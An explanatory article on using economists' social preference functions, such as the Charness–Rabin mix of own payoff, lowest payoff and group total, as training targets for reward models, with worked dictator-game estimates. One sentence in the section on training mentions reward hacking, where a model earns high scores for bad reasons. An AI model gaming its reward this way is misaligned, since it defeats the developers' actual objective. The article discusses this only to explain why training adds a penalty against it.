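# Social welfare preference models as targets for reward modelling from human feedback

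## Reward models and social preferences: the background

A social welfare preference model is a short mathematical function that describes how a person weighs their own gain against what other people receive. Economists developed such functions to explain why participants in experiments give up money to help strangers. The best-known version, from Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), combines the person's own payoff (what they receive, in money or another measured unit) with the payoff of whoever ends up worst off and the group's total payoff.

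Reward modelling is a machine learning technique in which developers train a reward model on human judgements so that it can score the outputs of another AI system. They then use the scores to train that system or to select among its outputs.

Social preferences matter for reward modelling when an AI system's output affects several people. An assistant might propose a division of a budget or a rota for a hospital ward, or give advice that helps the user but harms a neighbour. People who rate such outputs have views about who should get what, and the reward model learns these views along with everything else in the ratings. A designer could instead write such a view down as a function of the kind economists use to model social preferences, and use that as the training target.

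### How developers make a reward model

For many tasks, such as writing a good poem or a tactful reply, nobody can write a formula for success, so developers rely on human judgement instead. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual method, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers start with a language model that only continues text and train it on example questions and answers until it follows instructions. They then collect human preferences between its answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, the language model generates many new answers, the reward model scores each one, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

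*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists several forms of human feedback, including grading an answer on a scale, criticising it in words and writing a better one. The standard method instead has a rater compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, since few people can put a meaningful number on a paragraph but most can say which of two they prefer.

The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small added component that outputs a single number, the score. To connect scores with raters' picks, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

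P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 percent, that A is preferred. A gap of 3 between the scores gives 95 percent, and equal scores give 50 percent. Only the difference enters the formula, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73 percent. A reward model's score therefore has no zero point, and a score of 2 can be interpreted only relative to the alternatives' scores.

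Fitting the model means finding scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training lowers the average penalty over all comparisons. If 75 out of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, because the formula returns 75 percent at that gap. The size of the gap depends on how often raters pick each answer, since a single pick records only an order. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats the size of the gap as a measure of how strong the preference is.

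Developers then train the language model to produce text that scores highly. They add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because otherwise the model learns to produce text that earns high scores for bad reasons, a failure known as reward hacking. Alternatively, they can leave the language model unchanged, draw several candidate answers from it and keep the one with the highest score, which *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes as applying preferences after the fact. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

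Learning from human preferences is now one of several stages of training. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers reward correct answers directly. But no such check can settle who should gain at whose expense, so the training signal for outputs that involve this choice still has to come from human judgement or an explicit substitute for it.

### The same statistics in economics

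Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the Bradley–Terry formula is what economists call a binary logit model. In a logit choice model, the probability that a person chooses an option rises smoothly with the option's advantage in utility, a measure of how much the person wants it. Daniel McFadden developed this kind of analysis in the 1970s. It made it possible to predict public transport use, for example, according to the Nobel Prize's *Daniel L. McFadden* page. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that he drew on earlier work in psychology by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce.

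To model how commuters choose between the bus and the car, an economist might write a utility function of fare and travel time, then find the weights with which the logit formula best predicts the observed choices. A developer fits a reward model in much the same way, using raters' choices instead of commuters'. The important difference is that the developer replaces the economist's utility function, which has a few named variables, with a neural network that takes in raw text.

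When utility is measured in money, the formula also needs a number for how closely choices follow utility differences, which Charness and Rabin call the precision. At a precision of zero, both options are equally likely, and at a very high precision people almost always take the option with the higher utility. At a precision of 0.01, an advantage of 100 units of money gives a probability of 73 percent, the same as for the score gap of 1 above. A reward model needs no separate precision, since the network can stretch or shrink its scores.

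The utility function in this method can include more than the chooser's own costs and benefits. By the end of the 1990s, experimenters had plenty of evidence that people sacrifice money to share with others or to punish those who mistreat them, and economists began to add other people's payoffs to the function. Charness and Rabin sorted these models into families. In difference-aversion models, people dislike gaps between payoffs as such (inequality aversion) and may want to lower a richer person's payoff even when nobody gains from it. In social-welfare models, people like to raise everyone's payoff and care most about those who have least. In reciprocity models, people's concern for others depends on how fairly those others have behaved. Charness and Rabin then wrote one utility function that contained simple versions of all three as special cases, and used the logit method to see which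 weights fitted their participants' choices.

### The dictator game and three criteria

The simplest tool for observing such preferences is the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money and the other has no say. In the better-known ultimatum game, the recipient can refuse the offer, leaving both with nothing, so a generous proposer may simply fear refusal. Because the recipient in a dictator game cannot refuse and has done nothing to deserve reward or punishment, the division reflects the dictator's attitude to the distribution itself.

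In the classic dictator game, the dictator splits a fixed sum. The group total is the same however they split it, so researchers cannot tell from the split whether the dictator cares about the total. Charness and Rabin avoided this problem by having participants choose between two preset allocations with different totals. In one of their games, run at Berkeley, a participant could give 575 units of money to each of three people, including themselves, or give 900 to one of the others, 300 to the second and 600 to themselves. One hundred units were worth a dollar.

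| | Even division | Uneven division | Higher under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser's own payoff | 575 | 600 | Uneven division |
| Lowest payoff in the group | 575 | 300 | Even division |
| Group total | 1,725 | 1,800 | Uneven division |

Someone who cares only about their own gain chooses the uneven division, which pays them 25 units more. The total-payoff criterion, which many economists call efficiency, ranks outcomes by the sum of payoffs and also favours the uneven division. The maximin criterion ranks outcomes by the payoff of the worst-off person, so it favours the even division, where the lowest payoff is 575 rather than 300.

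Of the 24 participants, 54 percent chose the even division and 46 percent the uneven one. So a small majority gave up 25 cents of their own and 75 cents of the group's total so that nobody would receive as little as 300. That choice is consistent with maximin, but also with inequality aversion, because the even division gives everyone the same amount. Participants who chose the uneven division could have been selfish or could have cared about the total. To separate these motives, an experimenter needs many pairs of divisions in which they would lead to different choices.

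A reward model fitted to this pair alone would score the even division about 0.16 higher than the uneven one, because that gap reproduces the 54 percent preference for the even division. The model would predict that percentage perfectly but contain no information about the reasons for the choices.

### Choices, judgements and targets

Three questions are easily confused: what describes people's choices, what a rater's judgement expresses, and what an AI system should be trained towards. Answering one does not settle the others, so a function that fits people's behaviour does not by itself establish what an AI system should do.

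A descriptive model of people's choices is judged by how well it predicts them. A model of the Berkeley game does well if it puts the share of even divisions near 54 percent, whether or not the participants chose rightly. Economists in this tradition want to understand behaviour, and Rawat contrasts their "inference culture" with the "control culture" of reinforcement learning, whose researchers usually take the objective as given and look for the best way to act on it. In learning from human feedback, researchers estimate a quantity much as these economists would, then use it as the objective for reinforcement learning.

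A rater's judgement may differ from what the same person would choose. A dictator in an experiment is a stakeholder, whose own payoff depends on the decision, while a person who rates AI answers is typically a spectator, who gains nothing from either answer. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert draws on the economist Amartya Sen for a related distinction between choice ("what do I want?") and preference ("is X better than Y?"). A participant at Berkeley could have taken the 600 units and still thought the even division was the better outcome. That participant might well have rated the even division higher if an assistant had proposed the two divisions for three strangers.

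Ratings also reflect much that has nothing to do with distribution. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, and reward models can learn to favour answers for their length. The way options are displayed can influence which one people prefer, and a rater's preferences may shift over a long session even though the statistical model treats each judgement as independent. Raters who prefer an answer that proposes an even split may be responding to the split or to the clear prose around it. Some developers now have a language model label the comparisons, which adds another step between the label and any human attitude to who gets what.

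Choice data alone cannot determine what a system ought to be trained towards, because that is a normative question. Lambert cites Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". This is easy to miss because papers on human feedback use "value" both for an estimate of future reward, as in reinforcement learning, and for a principle, as in ethics. For a similar reason, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, prefer to think of reward models as targets for optimisation and not as accurate representations of human values. Rawat reaches much the same view from economics, and adds that somebody must decide whose preferences count, since a pool of hired contractors does not represent society.

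A model trained on scores that accurately describe people's choices can still choose very differently from those people, as the Berkeley numbers show. In the standard formulation, the ideal trained model produces each answer with a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(score / w), where w is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model proposes the two divisions equally often and w is 1, the score gap of 0.16 leads the trained model to propose the even division 54 percent of the time, as the participants did. If w is 0.05, it does so 96 percent of the time. The same scores describe the participants equally well in both cases, but the smaller weight turns a near tie into an almost fixed choice. A consistent policy may well be desirable, but choosing one is a decision about the target that the participants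 did not make.

### A written function or a learned score

A short written function appeals to designers because people can read it. It has few weights, and each has a plain meaning, such as how much the worst-off person's share matters relative to the total. The uneven division adds 75 units to the total but leaves the worst-off person with 275 fewer. Anyone who knows the weights can work out whether the function ranks that division higher, and can identify which weight to dispute if they object. A hospital or public agency could debate the weights before using a system, and later check whether the system's proposals agreed with them.

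A learned reward model's preferences are spread over the parameters of a large network, and developers discover them mainly by testing. Lambert and colleagues complained in 2023 that developers had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, although the finished chatbots received heavy scrutiny. Reward models are also not neutral about distribution, because the fitting procedure has to combine the preferences of raters who disagree. According to Rawat, it can then behave like a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing people against one another that nobody chose.

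The learned model can score any piece of text, and it can reflect considerations that no designer thought to list. The written function needs a payoff for every person affected. In a laboratory the experimenter supplies those numbers, but nobody supplies them for a reply to someone who asks whether to report a colleague. A short function also leaves things out by design. Charness and Rabin warned other experimentalists against rushing to calibrate highly simplified models that ignore reciprocity, because people in their own experiments became less willing to make sacrifices for someone who had acted selfishly.

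## The utility function: own payoff, lowest payoff and group total

Charness and Rabin built their function in two steps. They first defined a "disinterested" criterion, which scores an outcome without regard to which payoff is the chooser's. They then mixed that score with the chooser's own payoff. Both steps appear in an appendix to their article and apply to groups of any size, although most of their experiments involved two people.

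### The social criterion and the full function

For a group of N people with payoffs x1 to xN, the social criterion is

W = δ · min(x1, …, xN) + (1 − δ) · (x1 + … + xN)

The weight δ (delta) runs from 0, where W equals the sum of payoffs (the total-payoff criterion), to 1, where W equals the lowest payoff (the maximin criterion). Economists often call the maximin criterion Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. Between these extremes, δ determines how much the others must gain to offset a loss to the worst-off person. If an option takes 1 unit from that person, who remains the worst off, W rises only if the others together gain more than 1/(1 − δ) units, which is 2 units at δ = 0.5 and 10 units at δ = 0.9.

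The full function adds self-interest:

V = (1 − λ) · own payoff + λ · W

The weight λ (lambda) also runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 the chooser cares only about their own payoff. At λ = 1 they give their own payoff no extra weight, but it still counts because they belong to the group whose minimum and total make up W. The chooser's own payoff can therefore enter V by itself, as part of the total and, if they are the worst off, as the minimum.

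An earlier draft, Charness and Rabin's *Social Preferences* (2000), has the same function with γ in place of λ and uses the name "quasi-maximin preferences", which some later economists kept. Theorists have also studied W without the self-interested part. Bossert and Kamaga (2018), in *An axiomatization of the mixed utilitarian–maximin social welfare orderings*, derived the class of such mixtures from axioms, which are general principles that a ranking of outcomes should obey. Somebody who accepts the axioms still has to choose δ. Schneider and Kim (2020), in *The utilitarian–maximin social welfare function and anomalies in social choice*, gave a simple derivation and proposed the mixture as an objective for mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for auctions and similar institutions.

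### The two-person form

With two people the function becomes simpler, because the lowest payoff must belong to one or the other. When the chooser is ahead, it belongs to the other person:

V = (1 − λ) · own + λ · [δ · other + (1 − δ) · (own + other)]

The chooser's own payoff appears with weight 1 − λ and again with weight λ(1 − δ), which together make 1 − λδ. The other person's payoff appears with weights λδ and λ(1 − δ), which make λ. So

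V = (1 − λδ) · own + λ · other

When the chooser is behind, the lowest payoff is their own:

V = (1 − λ) · own + λ · [δ · own + (1 − δ) · (own + other)] = own + λ(1 − δ) · other

In both cases the two weights add up to 1 + λ(1 − δ). Dividing by that number changes no ranking and makes the weights sum to 1. The weight on the other person is then

ρ = λ / (1 + λ(1 − δ)) when the chooser is ahead

σ = λ(1 − δ) / (1 + λ(1 − δ)) when the chooser is behind

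and σ/ρ = 1 − δ. A larger λ raises both weights. A larger δ raises ρ and lowers σ, which shifts concern towards whoever has less, even if that is the chooser.

| λ | δ | ρ (ahead) | σ (behind) | What the chooser maximises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 0 | Own payoff |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | A mixture of all three |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Group total |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | An even mixture of lowest payoff and total |
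| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Lowest payoff |

The conversion also works in reverse, with δ = 1 − σ/ρ and λ = ρ/(1 − σ). This is useful because Charness and Rabin estimated ρ and σ from their data, while a designer would more naturally think in terms of λ and δ. Since λ cannot exceed 1, a pair of estimates can be converted only if ρ and σ add up to no more than 1. For example, a person with ρ = 0.8 and σ = 0.4 would need a λ of 1.33.

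### A sacrifice for someone who ends up richer

In several of their games, Charness and Rabin had participants choose between 400 for each of two people and a division that gave the other person 750 and the chooser 375. The chooser is level with the other person in the first division and behind in the second, so the formula for being behind covers both:

V(400 each) = 400 + λ(1 − δ) · 400

V(other 750, self 375) = 375 + λ(1 − δ) · 750

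The second is higher when 350 · λ(1 − δ) is more than 25, so λ(1 − δ) must exceed 1/14, or about 0.07. This requires λ to be above 1/7 at δ = 0.5 and above 5/7 at δ = 0.9. Once δ passes 13/14, no λ is large enough. The chooser would be the worst-off person in the unequal division, so a heavy weight on the lowest payoff protects the chooser's own payoff.

Charness and Rabin reported that about half of the participants gave up the 25 units when the other person had made no earlier move. The choices of this half put a lower bound on λ(1 − δ). Participants who kept the 400 are harder to interpret, because they could have been selfish, strongly committed to maximin or unwilling to end up with less than the other person.

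### Rival functions

Economists have combined the same payoffs in other ways. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed this formula for inequality aversion:

U = own − α · [Σ max(other − own, 0)] / (N − 1) − β · [Σ max(own − other, 0)] / (N − 1)

The sums run over the other N − 1 people. The weight α measures how much the person minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that being behind is at least as bad as being ahead, so α is at least β, and that β lies between 0 and 1. They set no upper limit on α. At β = 0.5, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. At α = 4, a person who is behind would give up a dollar to cost the other person 1.25 dollars.

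The textbook chapter *Distribution* points out that, for two people, this formula is the same as the one with ρ and σ, with β = ρ and α = −σ. In both theories, therefore, people who are ahead put a positive weight on the other's payoff. For people who are behind, that weight is positive in the Charness–Rabin function (unless δ = 1 or λ = 0) but negative in the Fehr–Schmidt function.

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels (2000) also modelled inequality aversion, but in their model a person compares their own payoff with the group's total. Fehr and Charness's review *Social Preferences* (2024) describes the model's utility function as depending on the person's own payoff and their share of the total. The ideal share is exactly 1/N, and how the rest is divided among the others makes no difference.

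James Andreoni and John Miller (2002) used a function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), a form that economists also use to describe how firms combine labour and machinery:

U = [(1 − a) · own^p + a · other^p]^(1/p)

Here a is the weight on the other person, and p, which is at most 1, controls the trade-off between equality and the total. At p = 1 the function is a weighted sum of the two payoffs. As p falls, extra money counts for more when it goes to the poorer person, and as p approaches negative infinity, the function approaches the lower of the two payoffs.

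Fehr and Charness consider the CES and Charness–Rabin functions qualitatively similar for two people, since neither puts a negative weight on anyone's payoff. But their shapes differ. In the Charness–Rabin function, the weight on the other person changes only where the two payoffs are equal, so a chooser with 400 values an extra unit for the other person at λ(1 − δ) of their own units whether that person has 800 or 4,000. In the CES function, this value declines gradually as the other person's payoff rises. With a = 0.5 and p close to 0, it is about half a unit when the other person has 800 and a tenth of a unit when they have 4,000.

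The last rival replaces W and has no term for self-interest. A power mean applies the CES idea to a whole group with equal weights:

M = [(x1^p + … + xN^p) / N]^(1/p)

Economists who study inequality know this as Anthony Atkinson's welfare function and usually write it with an inequality-aversion parameter equal to 1 − p. At p = 1 it is the ordinary average. Like W, it can also approach the lowest payoff, in this case as p falls towards minus infinity, but between these extremes everyone's position in the distribution matters.

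### Choices that separate the functions

Many choices cannot distinguish these functions. Suppose the chooser can keep 700 while the other person gets 200, or accept 600 so that both have 600. The Charness–Rabin function predicts the equal split if ρ is above 1/5, and the Fehr–Schmidt function predicts it if β is above 1/5. Since β and ρ are the same number, more choices of this kind cannot distinguish the functions. Engelmann and Strobel (2007), in *Preferences over Income Distributions*, a survey of dictator-game experiments, identified this as a general weakness of two-person games. Reducing the gap also helps the worse-off person when the chooser is ahead, and serves a wish to outdo the other when the chooser is behind.

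The table gives four choices that do better. Each cell gives the option that the function ranks higher, with any condition on the weights.

| Option A | Option B | Charness–Rabin | Fehr–Schmidt | Bolton–Ockenfels | CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 400, self 400 | Other 750, self 400 | B if λ(1 − δ) > 0 | A if α > 0 | A | B if a > 0 |
| Other 400, self 400 | Other 750, self 375 | B if λ(1 − δ) > 1/14 | A | A | B if a is large enough |
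| Other 800, self 200 | Other 0, self 0 | A | B if α > 1/3 | Either | A |
| Others 575 and 575, self 575 | Others 900 and 300, self 600 | A if δ > (1 + 2λ)/(14λ) | A if α + β > 1/6 | B | Two people only |

In the second row, the CES function requires a to be above 1/15 when p = 1 and above 1/8 when p = −1. Distinguishing it from the Charness–Rabin function therefore takes a series of choices in which the gap between the two people varies, rather than a single answer.

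The last row is the Berkeley game from the previous section. The chooser receives a third of the total either way, so the Bolton–Ockenfels model predicts that they take the option that gives them 25 more units. For a spectator with no stake in the outcome, λ is effectively 1, and the even division ranks higher when δ is above 3/14, or about 0.21. A power mean ranks the even division higher when p is below about 0.54.

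Experiments with three people can also test the two theories of inequality aversion against each other. In Engelmann and Strobel's experiment, the dictator had a fixed middle income and chose how much a richer and a poorer person would get. Suppose the dictator has 500 and can give the others either 900 and 400 or 1,000 and 100. The first option has the higher Fehr–Schmidt utility because both of the others' payoffs are closer to the dictator's. The second has the higher Bolton–Ockenfels utility because the dictator gets 31 percent of the total, which is closer to a third than the 28 percent in the first. The first has the higher Charness–Rabin utility for every δ, because both the lowest payoff and the total are higher.

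Another test is to let people choose from a continuous range. Engelmann and Strobel discuss an experiment by James Cox (2004) in which both people began with 10 dollars and the experimenter tripled whatever the dictator sent. If the dictator sends s dollars, V is (10 − s) + λ(1 − δ)(10 + 3s), which changes by 3λ(1 − δ) − 1 for each dollar sent. A dictator who maximises V therefore sends everything if λ(1 − δ) is above 1/3 and nothing if it is below. In the experiment, 63 percent sent money but only 13 percent sent all 10 dollars. Engelmann and Strobel concluded that a curved function would describe these people better. Because V has a straight-line form, a system trained to maximise it will tend to pick extreme divisions where a person would often have compromised.

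### Harm that benefits nobody

An AI system that divides money among other people has no payoff of its own. A designer would therefore use W alone, or use the user's payoff for the own-payoff term if the system acts on that user's behalf.

In either case, the function never ranks an outcome higher when someone loses and nobody gains, because lowering a payoff cannot raise the minimum or the total. If λ is above 0 and δ is below 1, such a loss always lowers V.

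Inequality aversion lacks this property. A person with 200 who faces someone with 800 has a Fehr–Schmidt utility of 200 − 600α. When α is above 1/3, this is negative, so that person would rather both received nothing. A system that maximised this function for such a user would throw away all 1,000 units, including the user's 200, to close the gap. Rejections of unfair offers in the ultimatum game look like this, and Charness and Rabin acknowledged that their distributional function cannot explain them. They attributed the rejections to reciprocity, which they modelled separately.

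The guarantee is weaker when δ is exactly 1, because W then depends only on the lowest payoff. Taking money from a rich person and destroying it leaves W unchanged, as long as they do not become the worst off. A system trained on pure maximin would therefore have no reason to prevent the waste. Even a small weight on the total removes this problem.

### People between the bottom and the top

Everyone except the worst-off person affects W only through the total. Payoffs of 100, 200 and 700 give the same W as payoffs of 100, 400 and 500 for every δ, because the minimum is 100 and the total 1,000 in both cases, even though the second-poorest person has twice as much in the second. For any δ below 1, moving from the second case to payoffs of 100, 200 and 710 would raise W, because the richest person's gain of 210 exceeds the second-poorest person's loss of 200.

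Charness and Rabin conceded in a footnote that it would be more realistic to let people care about the full distribution, with increasing weight on lower payoffs, but they kept their form because it was simpler. A power mean with p below 1 weights payoffs in this way. With p close to 0, it gives about 242 for the division with the 710 and 271 for the one with 400 in the middle. However, p is harder to explain to the public than a weight that sets how much the lowest payoff counts against the total.

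### Group size

W uses the sum of payoffs, not their average, so the same δ gives the lowest payoff less influence in larger groups. Suppose an option gives 1 unit to everyone in a group of N people except the worst-off person, who loses L units and remains the worst off. W changes by (1 − δ)(N − 1) − L. With δ = 0.5, W rises only if L is below 0.5 in a group of two, but it rises for any L below 49.5 in a group of 100.

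Someone who believes that benefits add up may find this correct. But if a designer chose δ = 0.5 by thinking about pairs of people and then applied it to a town, the target would give the worst-off resident very little protection. Replacing the sum with the average changes the limits to 0.33 for two people and 0.98 for 100, and the limit stays below 1 for a group of any size. A designer who prefers to keep the sum can raise δ as the group grows. Setting δ to N/(N + 1), which is 0.67 for two people and 0.99 for 100, gives the lowest payoff and the average equal weight.

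The meaning of λ also changes with group size. Take a chooser who is not the worst off and has λ = δ = 0.5. With one other person, the chooser would give up 1 unit if the other gained more than 1.5. In a group of 100, the chooser would do so if each of the other 99 gained slightly more than 0.03. Weights estimated from two-person games therefore cannot be applied unchanged to decisions that affect a large group. Fehr and Schmidt avoided a similar problem by dividing their inequality terms by N − 1, so that the strength of inequality aversion relative to own payoff would not depend on the number of players, N.

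### Comparable payoffs

W also requires payoffs that are comparable across people. Finding the minimum means comparing payoff levels to see who is worse off, while calculating the total means weighing one person's gains against another's losses. Laboratory experiments make both comparisons in money. Elsewhere, payoffs might measure health or satisfaction, and the choice of scale can determine the result.

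Suppose one option gives Ann 60 and Ben 50, and another gives Ann 40 and Ben 80. Maximin favours the first, because its lowest payoff is 50 rather than 40, but the second has the higher total, 120 against 110. If we measure Ben's payoffs in units twice as large, his 50 becomes 25 and his 80 becomes 40. The lowest payoffs are now 25 and 40, and the totals 85 and 80, so both criteria reverse their rankings even though Ann and Ben receive the same things as before.

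Moving the zero point of Ben's scale can change the maximin choice but not the order of the totals. Subtracting 20 from each of his original numbers makes the totals 90 and 100 and the lowest payoffs 30 and 40, so maximin now selects the second option. Reward model scores have no fixed zero point. If a designer fits a separate model to each person and then looks for the lowest score, the result can therefore depend on a constant that the fitting procedure doesn't determine.

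## Fitting the function to people's choices

Nobody can observe λ or δ directly, so economists infer them from choices between allocations with known payoffs. Charness and Rabin did this with 903 decisions from their two-person games. The chooser was a dictator in 232 decisions. In the remaining 671, the other player moved first and could either take a fixed outcome or hand over the choice. No participant made more than eight decisions in all, which is too few to estimate several weights for each person. Charness and Rabin therefore fitted one set of weights to everybody, as if a single person had made all 903 decisions with some error.

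### Maximum likelihood

The weight on the other person's payoff is ρ when the chooser is ahead and σ when the chooser is behind. Maximum likelihood estimation, which developers also use to fit reward models, finds the values of ρ, σ and the precision that make the recorded choices most probable. Trial values of these parameters give each option a utility, and the logit formula converts the difference between the two utilities into a probability for the option that the participant took. The log-likelihood is the sum of the natural logarithms of all 903 probabilities, a negative number that is closer to zero when the fit is better. A computer adjusts the trial values until no further change raises the log-likelihood.

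In one game, 32 dictators at Berkeley chose between 400 for each player and a division with 750 for the other player and 375 for themselves. With σ = 0.023 and a precision of 0.015, the equal split has a utility of 400 and the unequal one has 375 + 0.023 · 375, or 383.6. Multiplying the difference of 16.4 by 0.015 gives 0.25, which the logit formula converts to a 44 percent chance of the unequal division. Sixteen participants chose each option, so the game contributes 16 · ln(0.44) + 16 · ln(0.56), or about −22.4, to the log-likelihood. A prediction of 50 percent would have raised this slightly to −22.2, but the estimation does not select the parameter values that give this prediction because they would fit the other games less well.

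Charness and Rabin also estimated a reciprocity weight, which lowers both ρ and σ after the other player has misbehaved. A first mover misbehaves, for example, by giving up 550 for each player in the hope of getting 750. By fixing some weights at zero and estimating the rest, they compared seven models:

| Model | ρ (ahead) | σ (behind) | Reduction after misbehaviour | Precision | Log-likelihood |
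|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | −593.4 |
| Same weight ahead and behind | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0 | 0.005 | −574.5 |
| Weight only when behind | 0 | 0.118 | 0 | 0.004 | −591.5 |
| Weight only when ahead | 0.422 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | −527.9 |
| Separate weights | 0.423 | −0.014 | 0 | 0.014 | −527.7 |
| Weight only when ahead, with reciprocity | 0.425 | 0 | 0.089 | 0.015 | −523.7 |
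| Separate weights, with reciprocity | 0.424 | 0.023 | 0.111 | 0.015 | −523.1 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from letting people care more about the other player when they are ahead. Once the model includes ρ, adding σ barely changes the fit. Statisticians test such an addition by doubling the gain in log-likelihood and comparing it with a threshold, here 3.84. Charness and Rabin obtained 0.54 for adding σ and 9.18 for adding reciprocity. They cautioned that the test treats decisions by the same person as independent, which overstates the evidence.

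Even the best model predicts individual choices poorly. Predicting every decision by coin toss has a log-likelihood of −625.9. The last model gives the participants' actual choices a geometric mean probability of 56 percent, compared with 52 percent for pure self-interest and 50 percent for the coin toss. No model that treats everyone alike can predict individual choices well in a game where people split evenly.

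### Converting the estimates to λ and δ

Substituting the values in the last row of the table into δ = 1 − σ/ρ and λ = ρ/(1 − σ) gives δ = 0.95 and λ = 0.43. By these estimates, the average participant gave social welfare a little less weight than their own payoff, and within social welfare cared almost entirely about the lowest payoff.

Without reciprocity, the same conversion gives λ = 0.42 and δ = 1.03. A δ above 1 is outside the permitted range because it would put a negative weight on the group total. Here δ exceeds 1 because σ is slightly negative, though not significantly different from zero. The data therefore do not contradict the function, but they allow only a rough estimate of δ. If the 903 decisions were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for σ in the last row would run from about −0.02 to 0.06. With ρ held at 0.424, that corresponds to a δ from about 0.85 to just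 over 1.

At δ = 0.85, the others must gain more than 6.7 units to offset a loss of 1 unit to the worst-off person, and at δ = 0.95 they must gain more than 20.

The two conversions also show how leaving a motive out of the model distorts the estimates. Some participants refused to help a richer player because that player had just treated them badly. Without a reciprocity weight, the model can account for these refusals only through a lower general weight on people who are ahead, so σ falls and δ rises. A designer who used this δ would give the worst-off person extra weight that reflects participants' resentment.

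### What a single set of weights hides

The estimates in the last row give a prediction for each dictator game. The table below lists the other player's payoff first, then the chooser's.

| First option | Second option | Higher fitted utility | Predicted share choosing second | Actual share choosing second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 | 750, 400 | Second | 53% | 69% |
| 400, 400 | 750, 375 | First | 44% | 48% in Barcelona, 50% at Berkeley |
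| 800, 200 | 0, 0 | First | 4% | 0% |
| 300, 600 | 700, 500 | Second | 62% | 33% |
| 200, 700 | 600, 600 | Second | 84% | 73% |
| 0, 800 | 400, 400 | First | 29% | 22% |

The 44 percent predicted in the second row is close to what people did, but the match is misleading. A person with the fitted weights prefers the equal split, so the model counts every choice of the other option as an error, and it predicts that many errors only because its precision is low. It seems much more likely that many of the participants who gave up 25 units to add 350 to someone else's payoff meant to do so.

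The difference is not visible in the data, but it affects what a system does when it optimises the function. An optimiser given the fitted utility without noise would always choose the equal split, although half of the people chose a different outcome. It would do worse in the fourth row, where it would always give the other player 700 and the chooser 500, which two thirds of the participants declined to do.

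An even split between two options can arise when everybody is nearly indifferent, or when half of the people firmly prefer one option and half firmly prefer the other. A pooled logit model describes both populations with the same probability. However, a system that must choose once for the whole group should treat them differently, because in the second population either choice goes against the firm preference of half of the people.

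Charness and Rabin regarded the noise term as only a crude stand-in for differences between people, and warned that one could not tell from their estimates how common each kind of preference was. They added that the fitted values depended on which games they had chosen to run.

### Estimating δ from spectators

The dictators' own money was at stake, so their choices reveal δ only indirectly, through how much less they cared about someone richer than themselves. A dislike of being behind lowers σ and so raises the estimate of δ, even for someone with no special concern for the worst off. Choices by spectators, who have no money at stake, avoid this problem.

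In two of the Barcelona games, a third participant chose how to divide money between two others and received the same amount, x, regardless of the choice. Charness and Rabin kept x hidden until the end to discourage choosers from comparing the others' payoffs with their own. If x is not the lowest payoff, it doesn't affect the choice, which depends only on δ.

In the first game, people chose between giving the two others 400 each and giving one 750 and the other 375. The equal split raises the lowest payoff by 25 but lowers the total by 325, so it has the higher W if 25δ > 325(1 − δ), or δ is above about 0.929. In the second game, the choice was between 400 each and 1,200 for one and nothing for the other. The equal split raises the lowest payoff by 400 and lowers the total by 400, so it has the higher W if δ is above 0.5.

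In the first game, 46 percent chose the equal split, which implies that their δ was above 0.929. In the second game, 18 percent chose 1,200 and nothing, which implies a δ below 0.5. If both groups came from the same population, the remaining 36 percent had a δ between these two switching points. The pooled estimate of 0.95 would place everyone above 0.929.

These percentages come from 24 people in the first game and 22 others in the second. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 28 to 65 percent for the top group and from 7 to 39 percent for the bottom one. The percentages are also harder to interpret because some choosers may have guessed that the hidden payoff, x, was low. If x were 200, the chooser would be the worst-off person under either option in the first game, so anyone with a δ below 1 would choose the larger total. In the second game, the same guess would move the switching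 point from 0.5 to 0.67.

A designer who wanted a more exact δ for a particular person, such as a hospital manager, could choose each question based on the previous answers. W is linear in δ, so the ranking of any two allocations reverses at most once as δ increases. Someone who prefers 400 each to 1,200 and nothing has a δ above 0.5. The designer could then offer 400 each or 800 and 300, for which the ranking reverses at 0.75. Each answer halves the remaining range, so after seven consistent answers it would be narrower than 0.01. People make errors, so the designer would have to repeat the questions whose switching point is close to the person's δ, where the choice is hardest.

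### What choices cannot identify

Some features of a utility function cannot be inferred from choices, however many a researcher collects. The first is its scale, because doubling every utility and halving the precision leaves every choice probability unchanged. Charness and Rabin fixed the scale by making the weights on the two payoffs sum to 1, so that an allocation of 400 each always has a utility of 400. At λ = 1 and δ = 0, the unscaled function V equals the sum of the two payoffs, which is twice the scaled utility, so its fitted precision would be half as large.

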